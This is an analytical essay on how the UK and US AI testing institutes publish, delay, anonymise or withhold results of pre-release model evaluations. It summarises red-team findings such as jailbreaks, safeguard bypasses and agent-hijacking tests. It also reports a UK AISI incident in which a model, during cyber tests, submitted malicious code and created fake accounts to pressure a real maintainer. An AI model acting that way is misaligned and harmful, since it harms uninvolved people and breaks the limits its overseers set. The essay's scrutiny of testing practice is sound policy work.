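A system card can leave the results of government testing to the government's own report, as Anthropic's did for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The introduction to the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions that the American and British institutes tested the model before release. It presents this as part of Anthropic's work with outside experts and then mentions another assessment by METR, but the passage gives no results. A customer who read only this passage would learn that two governments had tested the model, which might sound reassuring, but not that both had got past its safeguards.

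Anthropic knew more than this when it launched the model, because the institutes had already given it their findings. It may have had good reason to be brief, since the institutes were still preparing their report and Anthropic may not have been free to publish their results first. But it could have repeated their warning that testing did not amount to approval, which customers could not read until the joint report came out four weeks later.

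Anthropic's later card for Mythos Preview also covers external testing briefly, in a section of less than a page. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic cites METR's tests as consistent with its own view that the models posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. It had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted both models to selected American organisations. The restriction alone therefore doesn't explain why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

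Outside its system cards, Anthropic has described one set of UK AISI tests in much more detail. During these cyber tests of Mythos 5, the model took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI published an incident report in August 2026, and on 23 October it and Anthropic each published their own analysis.

Anthropic and UK AISI emphasize different facts in their opening summaries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) begins by stating that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, that UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and that the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic adds that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) starts with the worst case, in which Mythos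 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The institute calls the incident serious, though it caused no real-world harm.

The accounts are compatible, but Anthropic's opening did not say what the model had done, and UK AISI's did not say how often. Each opening also included a detail that reflected less well on the other organisation. Anthropic mentioned the testers' decision to allow internet access, and UK AISI described the model's behaviour in detail. Readers could easily compare the two accounts because they were published on the same day and linked to each other.

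### How long the public waits

In the six cases below, the government's text came out between six days and eight weeks after the launch.

| Model | Launch | Government's text | Gap | Whose document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days | US AISI and UK AISI |
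| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (limited release) | 13 April 2026 | 6 days | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 (limited release) | 4 August 2026 | 56 days | UK AISI (incident report) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 (limited release) | 2 December 2026 | 23 days | UK AISI |

The full report on Sonnet gives the launch date as both 22 October and 10 October, but the model's technical name contains the later date. The report on Mythos Preview must have appeared on Monday 13 April, because it came out on a Monday, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*, and the software developer Simon Willison had linked to it by Tuesday 14 April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026). Jones wrote on Wednesday 9 September that OpenAI had released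 Astra "last Thursday". The launch dates of the two later Mythos models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The longest gap, 56 days, is a special case. UK AISI identified the Mythos 5 incident in July, and the reference number of its incident report contains the date 28 July. If staff recorded the incident that day, they published within about a week, and most of the gap had passed before they had anything to report.

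The table covers only cases where a government published something. The public may never see results from many of CAISI's evaluations, so the usual wait for a government finding is probably much longer than the figures in the table.

### Why the date matters

A finding can protect a model's first users only if the developer receives it before launch and acts on it. The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings on Sonnet and o1 early enough for the companies to act before launch, but the public usually can't tell whether a company has used such findings. The joint summary on Sonnet describes "the version of the safeguards" that the institutes tested, but not whether Anthropic improved them afterwards. The institutes planned more extensive tests after release, which could have shown whether it had.

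A report published four weeks after launch is too late for anyone who chose the model on the first day. By then, a company might have built Sonnet into its customer service without knowing how easily people could get past the model's safeguards. The company could still add its own protections, but that would probably cost more than choosing a different model at the start.

The delay matters less when a developer releases a model in stages. Only selected partners had Mythos Preview when UK AISI published its report, so most organisations could learn about the danger before the model, or another like it, became widely available. The institute advised them to take precautions such as installing security updates promptly and controlling who has access to their systems. Willison passed on Drew Breunig's argument that defenders would have to spend more on finding weaknesses with AI than attackers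 spend on exploiting them. Breunig based this on the institute's finding that the model did better as testers let it use more computing power.

The limited release of Mythos 5.2 offers less protection because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on the same day. The two are the same underlying model, although Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. By the time UK AISI published its results on Mythos 5.2, people had been using Fable 5.2 for more than three weeks.

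Late findings can still influence the next model. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests. Those disclosures presumably included the British incident report of four weeks earlier. According to eWeek, Anthropic also paused some external cyber tests and tightened containment and monitoring.

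Short test periods limit what officials can claim. For the 2024 reports, staff ran trial versions of their tests and looked for faults that might be holding the model back before running the full set. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so staff made more repairs and ran everything again. This took time they could have spent looking for hidden abilities. The institutes expected that users with more time would find better ways to work with both models, and more thorough ways around Sonnet's safeguards.

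A success in a short test is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. Mythos Preview showed that it could complete the network attack under the test conditions by doing so three times, but its failure on Cooling Tower showed only that it had not managed it yet. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI tested a newer version of the model in May 2026, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the original network attack in six. The institute's April results were out of date within a month, which illustrates why it suggested in 2024 that models be tested again after major updates.

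Testing bodies could publish sooner, but they would probably make more mistakes. The o1 summary contained a wrong or outdated score even after 13 days. As a compromise, they could publish a short notice on launch day and the full results later. The notice could name the version tested, list the areas covered, and say whether the safeguards were on and whether testing had finished. None of this would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, and it would let customers know that a government report was coming. The developer would still have to tell the testers the launch date in advance and agree to the notice.

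## Anonymised, aggregate and selective reporting

A testing body can hide which model produced a result by giving the model a false name or by pooling its results with those of other models. A false name still lets readers see one model's strengths and weaknesses together, which pooling prevents. UK AISI has tried both methods. CAISI has mostly published reports that name the model, but since 2025 it has chosen Chinese models for them.

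### The colour-named results of 2024

UK AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. It had tested five language models the previous month and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It disclosed only that major labs had released the models and that the public was already using them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

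The hacking test had 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 that experts wrote privately for the institute. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but struggled with the university ones. On more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, most models did about as well as human experts. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the software tasks that would take a person less than an hour, but none of the longer ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks.

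The institute also asked four of the models harmful questions, first plainly and then with simple attacks of its own. Most of the models usually refused the plain questions, but Green answered up to 28% of the private set. With the attacks, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

Because the colours stayed the same throughout, readers could build a rough profile of each model. Green did slightly worse than human experts on the science questions, completed few of the software tasks, and was unusually willing to answer harmful questions. A customer would want to avoid such a model but could not tell which one it was. The profiles also had gaps because the institute ran some tests on only some of the models. It published no safeguard results for Yellow, for example.

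The developers learned more than their customers did. UK AISI gave each company detailed findings on its own model, so the company could probably work out which colour represented its model and see how it compared with four unnamed competitors.

False names may not keep a model anonymous for long. All five models were on the market and several of the tests were public, so a researcher could have run the same tests on the most likely models and looked for matching scores. Any match would have been uncertain, because developers update their models and the institute used its own testing software. A testing body could make identification harder by publishing less precise figures or relying on private tests, but this would also make the results harder for outsiders to check.

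UK AISI did not explain why it hid the names. Protecting trade secrets is not a very convincing reason, since anyone could already use the models. The institute may have wanted to keep the companies' goodwill because it was seeking access to unreleased models. On the same day, its chair wrote in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had already tested one frontier model before release and would share more about such testing "in due course".

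### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For the next year and a half, UK AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and concentrates on leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

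| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under ten minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on tests of self-replication, the ability to copy oneself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% |
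| Score on biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher |

The biology figures are easy to misread because they are relative. Experts scored 38% on these difficult questions, so a model that did 60% better got about 61% of them right. The institute also found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone.

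UK AISI grouped the results by subject and by date. Many of its charts have a "best so far" line, which rises only when a new model beats the record. This shows well how quickly the most advanced models are improving, but the line omits later models that did worse. The institute wrote that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers.

A minister planning cyber defences can learn a lot from a report that doesn't name the models tested. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight hours in two years. The institute warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but even the past trend is a reason to prepare early.

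The report is much less useful to a customer. UK AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some were far harder to exploit than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. Protection varied across companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions would want to know which of the two it was buying. Choosing the newest model would not reliably get it the strongest safeguards, because companies differ so much.

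Dates can help identify some of the anonymised models. The *Trends Report* says that in 2025 UK AISI tested the first model to complete an expert-level hacking task. UK AISI's later report on Claude Mythos Preview says that no model could do this before April 2025, and only a few leading models came out around then. Because the charts in the *Trends Report* track the highest-scoring models, such clues are more likely to identify the most capable model than the one with the weakest safeguards.

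UK AISI had listed no second edition on its blog by late November 2026, but it had updated parts of the first. In May 2026, it found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so the eight-month figure is out of date. In July, it put the gap in cyber abilities between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

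### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published at least six reports devoted to named Chinese models. NIST's running list of the centre's publications omits at least one of these reports, so there may be others.

The series began in autumn 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI then evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It published three reports between May and July 2026, one jointly with UK AISI. The latest report, on GLM-5.3, appeared on 17 September, according to an analysis by Anthropic staff, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

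| Model | Developer | Report published | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | Autumn 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | After tests in November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading models |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
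| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 | Well behind the leading models in cyber abilities |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 17 September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model in cyber tests |

The last three came out after the US halted public test reports in June 2026, so the halt did not immediately end reports on Chinese models.

For the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, CAISI ran nine sets of tests in five areas: cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the tests before seeing the results and compared the model with three American ones. Six of the tests appear below. CAISI built PortBench and kept it private, so the developer could not have trained its model on it. The questions for the abstract reasoning test were not public either.

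| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Fixing real software faults | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
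| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Overall ability score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

CAISI calculated the overall score with item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

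DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference, which would matter to a buyer relying on DeepSeek's figures, came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not included in its technical report. V4 Pro was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the science questions but 34 points behind on PortBench.

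The report also includes results favourable to DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven sets of tests for which CAISI could compare costs. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that performed well enough on public tests without costing far more per unit of text.

Naming models also lets readers check one government report against another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave the model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The joint report on Kimi K3, published six days later, gave it 24% on the same test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers may have changed their settings, and the difference is too small to affect the conclusions. But outside readers could not have noticed it if the reports had called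 GLM-5.2 "Model A" and "Model F".

### Completed and published evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, though some secondary accounts wrongly state that it had published 40. The known public reports on named models at that date were the two joint reports of 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the first three reports on Chinese models.

Dividing five by 40 does not show what share of its results CAISI had published, because NIST did not explain what it counts as an evaluation. Testing one model for both chemical and cyber risks could count as one evaluation or two, and the first DeepSeek report covered several models. CAISI may also have described some findings in general terms in its publications on methods. Even so, the public had seen named reports on only a handful of models.

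Selective publication can hide how common serious weaknesses are. Suppose a testing body tests 40 models and publishes reports on eight of them, and six of those reports describe a serious weakness. The share of all tested models with a serious weakness could be anywhere from 15% (six of 40), if none of the 32 unreported models has one, to 95% (38 of 40), if they all do. A reader who saw only the published reports might conclude that it was three-quarters.

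If the testing body had picked those eight at random, three-quarters would be a reasonable but rough estimate for the whole group. If it picked them because they were foreign, or because their developers could not object, the published reports would be a poor guide to the others. More reports of the same kind would not help much, because a reader with twenty reports on Chinese models would still have to guess about American ones.

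The testing body could remove the uncertainty by also publishing a total, such as 14 of the 40 models having a serious weakness, without naming any more of them. Readers would then know that the eight published cases were unusually bad. A total can still expose individual models when the result is extreme. For example, UK AISI found that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. That finding applies to each of those systems, although the institute did not name them in the *Trends Report*.

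### Arguments about naming only some models

One practical reason for CAISI to publish more about open-weight models is that it doesn't need the developer's permission to test them. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, it downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service, so it received no confidential information from Z.ai. The developer of a closed model can ask for confidentiality in return for giving testers special access.

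This explains the silence about unreleased American models better than the silence about those already on sale. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI published scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including results for the safeguards on their publicly available versions. So it could already publish some named results on American products, whether or not it had asked the companies first. A government can also report on a model before its weights are public. The two institutes published the Kimi K3 report four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights.

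Another defence of anonymity is that names could guide attackers, for example by showing criminals which model readily helps with cyberattacks. But this argument seems stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard before the report comes out. As UK AISI explained in its July 2026 analysis, once the weights of an open model are public, people can remove its safeguards and run copies that nobody can monitor, and the developer can't recall them.

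Still, attackers may learn little from a report on an open-weight model that they couldn't find out for themselves. They can download the model and try it in private, whereas someone who attacks a closed model's safeguards risks being noticed by the company. Defenders benefit from knowing how soon dangerous abilities will be widely available. On balance, this favours naming open-weight models while leaving out the details of successful attacks, and naming closed models after the developer has fixed the problem.

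The main objection to CAISI's choices is that buyers read about the faults of foreign competitors but seldom about those of American products. The title of the first DeepSeek report included the words "Shortcomings and Risks". The wording of the joint report on Kimi K3 also treats the two sides differently. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. A higher score on this test means a model is more dangerous as well as more capable, so the report names the less dangerous model and describes the more dangerous ones only as a group.

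Companies can use this imbalance to their advantage. Fasano and colleagues' analysis of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, cited CAISI's assessment of it alongside Anthropic's own tests. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and failed against Claude models with safeguards. Their findings may well be right, but Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, which has no recent CAISI report devoted to Claude to cite in reply.

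CAISI has published good news about Chinese models as well as bad. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and that none of 31 public attacks could hijack it when it worked as an agent with emails, calendars and documents. It also found that the model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building a working attack, and that it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI reported some results for American models too, including that GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the hacking challenges and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%. But it included these models mainly as a yardstick. It chose comparisons that would help readers judge GLM-5.2, and it did not examine each American model's weaknesses in the same depth.

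All six CAISI reports concern Chinese models that were open-weight or about to become so, which makes it hard to tell whether CAISI selects models by country or by access. A report on an American open-weight model would help to separate the two explanations, since CAISI could also test that model without the developer's permission. NIST's list includes no report devoted to such a model.

Governments other than the United States have also reported on Chinese open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because the weights of these models are public, several governments can easily test the same one.

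UK AISI, like CAISI, depends on voluntary access, yet it has published named reports on American models throughout 2026. That weakens the claim that a testing body must stay silent about closed models to keep its access, although the British institute's recent trouble getting models before release shows that access is not secure. Its reporting is also uneven. In the titles and summaries on its blog, it names models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but none from Google, with which it has a research partnership. Google's models may appear in the full text of some studies, and the institute may have had reasons unrelated to the partnership for its choices. A customer comparing Gemini with Claude would still find much more British government evidence about Claude.

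## How the United States stopped publishing its test reports in 2026

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, had held back a finished report on AI weaknesses more than a year earlier, apparently without being ordered to.

### The report that NIST held back

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days trying to break AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the exercise, drawing on reporting by *Wired*. NIST ran it with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's open-weight language model Llama, a modelling platform called Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator, and security software from Robust Intelligence, a firm Cisco now owns. The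 companies sent staff to the event, so they presumably learned of at least some weaknesses there.

The exercise followed AI 600-1, NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, which covers harms such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to AI tools. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The researchers also reportedly found that some of NIST's categories were too vague to use in practice.

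NIST never published the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected resistance to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

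These explanations come from unnamed people, and several could be partly right. NIST was willing to publish some awkward results at the time. In November 2024, the American institute and its British partner reported that both had got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But that report focused on biology, hacking and software, while the unpublished one covered more politically contentious subjects such as disinformation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the term "misinformation" from NIST's guidance, and also for red-teaming much like the exercise in Arlington.

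Security was probably not the main reason for holding the report back. If it had been, NIST could have removed the working attacks and published the rest. The criticism of NIST's vague categories would have helped any company that used the guidance without teaching attackers anything.

### Secrecy in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries 60 days to set up a new system for assessing AI models. The defense secretary acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention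 CAISI.

The new system relies on "a classified benchmarking process" to measure advanced cyber abilities. Officials must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not define the term. A developer therefore can't tell from the order whether its model is covered and has to ask the government.

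Officials are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not mention sharing them with customers or the public, and it is vague about who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd thought the NSA director does, but the sentence about the director refers only to "such a determination", which may mean just the decision about the threshold. Even a model's developer has no guaranteed right to its results. If a model broke into a simulated power-grid control system during a classified test, the NSA could tell the developer that the model is covered without revealing which task it completed. The developer would then know that officials were worried but might not know which safeguard to strengthen.

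Participating developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get it before the public. Public release could come much later, although press accounts often describe the window as the 30 days before it. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's window would open in early September. Officials could then finish their assessment nearly two months before the public could use the model.

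The government's access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These rules presumably bind officials more than the company, since they govern what officials receive. Trump left the details to the framework that the agencies had to write. The rules could be read as barring officials from revealing just the model's design or launch date or, more strictly, anything they learned from the model, including how dangerous it was.

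The order also rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence for new models. This limits the government's power over developers, but it may also limit what the public learns, because a regulator that refused a licence would normally have to record the decision and give reasons. Officials in a voluntary scheme can raise a concern in a meeting and leave no public record.

The order does not prohibit CAISI from publishing unclassified results. Its staff could not publish what they learned from the classified tests, but they had their own tests and had been publishing some of the scores. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current web page, still gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. Someone therefore had to give a separate instruction to stop the centre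 from publishing its unclassified results.

### The instruction to CAISI

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, who said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

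The stated background was growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This concern is a good reason to test the models, but it does not explain why a report would make them more dangerous. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network can do so whether or not CAISI writes about it. A report would add to the danger only if it told attackers something useful that they did not already know.

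Rivalry inside the government may also have played a part. The *Journal* described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials believed that the order assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. A testing centre that publishes its findings can build a public reputation and contradict other agencies, which is harder without public reports. But this explanation also depends on unnamed sources, and officials could have been sincerely concerned about security while also wanting to control the work.

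There is little sign that the main American developers wanted a weaker CAISI. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened only the week before. That doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted the reports published, since a company could want CAISI to have more staff and money but still prefer to keep the results private.

In a statement to the *Journal* that did not address publication, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort." Senator Budd (2026) cited the report later that month in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

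The *Journal*'s sources said the pause would last while the government implemented the order. It has no obvious end, because the order directs officials to "develop and maintain" the classified tests, which is a continuing job. If implementation meant only setting up the new system, the pause could have ended by the 1 August deadline. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, and the White House had not answered specific questions about it.

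CAISI still published some of its research after the halt. Its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, 38 days after news of the halt. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June and CAISI finished its work on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), so the report was not left over from before the halt. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed.

The centre has also continued to publish on methods. NIST's list of the centre's output includes guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing. The draft on measuring uplift, released in November, is open for comments until 22 February 2027. Neither document reports on a particular American product.

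The halt is therefore hard to see in a count of reports. CAISI published three reports on named Chinese models in the seven months from 30 September 2025 to 1 May 2026, and three more in the two months from 17 July to 17 September. It had not published a report devoted to an American model since December 2024, so judging by the published reports alone, the instruction stopped very little.

The halt may have prevented new reports. CAISI had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI five weeks earlier, and it was testing unreleased models from several companies. CAISI might have planned to publish some of those results, but no such plan is public.

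System cards have not supplied the missing results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may not have been free to describe its findings. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before.

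Officials do not appear to have explained why reports on Chinese models could continue. They may have exempted models that anyone can download, or wanted to keep warning buyers about Chinese products. The reports published after the halt contain plenty of information about cyber abilities, so the rule cannot simply be that such results are too dangerous to publish.

### A model withdrawn for reasons the public could not read

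Events later in June showed how much could depend on unpublished findings. The government effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, and worked with Anthropic to improve their security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fable 5 was the public version, so the decision affected ordinary customers as well as Anthropic's selected partners.

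In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the *Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, bioweapons and other harms by wording their requests in certain ways. Ramkumar added that few specifics were known. The public did not learn how often the method worked, what the model then produced, or whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

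CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the centre's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Outsiders can't check this, because neither the evaluations nor the reasons for the decision are public.

Officials had a good case for withholding the exact requests while the weakness remained. That case weakened after Anthropic improved the models' security and the government allowed them back. Officials could then have published the type of weakness and the success rate before and after the repair. This would have given a company that had built its software on Fable 5 some idea whether the same thing might happen again.

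### The August framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it.

On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini. Forlini called the document a "current draft" but wrote that it was unclear whether officials had finished it. If they had not, the companies may still have been able to influence it. Three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep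 AI framework under wraps*. The White House declined to comment.

The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but neither classifies the framework nor requires officials to publish it. Staff from several companies discussed the framework at the White House, which suggests that the version they saw was unclassified, although some of them may have had security clearances. If that version was unclassified, officials chose to withhold it when no classification rule required them to. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by Protect Democracy has since produced 132 pages of related records, nearly all redacted.

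Some of the framework's contents leaked within days. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release.

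The executive order bases coverage on a threshold of cyber ability, while the "national security risks" in the leaked definition could also include help with biological or chemical weapons. The full text may resolve this difference. For now, a developer that was not at the meeting could not tell whether a model with modest hacking skills but unusual knowledge of biological viruses would need a review.

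The sources also said that during the 30-day review, officials would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and keep detailed logs of who did. Staff from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This would make the results more relevant to the product customers get, but leave less time to fix any weaknesses before launch.

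Leaving open models out of the framework fits the pattern of publication since July. A closed American model with strong cyber abilities may go through a classified assessment under nondisclosure terms, while CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model with similar abilities and publish a long report on it. The GLM-5.2 report has 21 pages and describes the tests and how NIST set them up. The exclusion may be sensible, since the government can't usefully review a model in secret when everyone already has it. But the public then learns most about models that are often behind the leading American ones.

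Critics objected mainly that only some companies could read the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and said that the government could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also criticised the rules' scope, because the leaked parts did not seem to address many of the central concerns about AI safety.

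More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included Americans for Prosperity, which favours small government, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation. The organisations argued that secrecy could entrench the largest developers, because these developers could design their models and launch plans around rules that their competitors had to guess.

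This argument is strongest for a small developer of closed models that is close to the frontier. Suppose it promises customers a new model in three weeks and then learns that officials expect a 30-day review. It would have to break its promise or skip the review, while a larger company that had read the framework could have planned for the delay. Developers of open models have less to fear if the leaks are right, but they have to rely on news reports to know that they are exempt. Fewer small companies may have been left out than the letter suggests, since some attended the August meeting.

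The scheme is voluntary, but after the government's action against Anthropic in June, a company might reasonably fear the consequences of refusing to take part. The Next Web argued that classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and the preview period together create a barrier that companies cannot publicly assess or challenge.

### What publication could give an attacker

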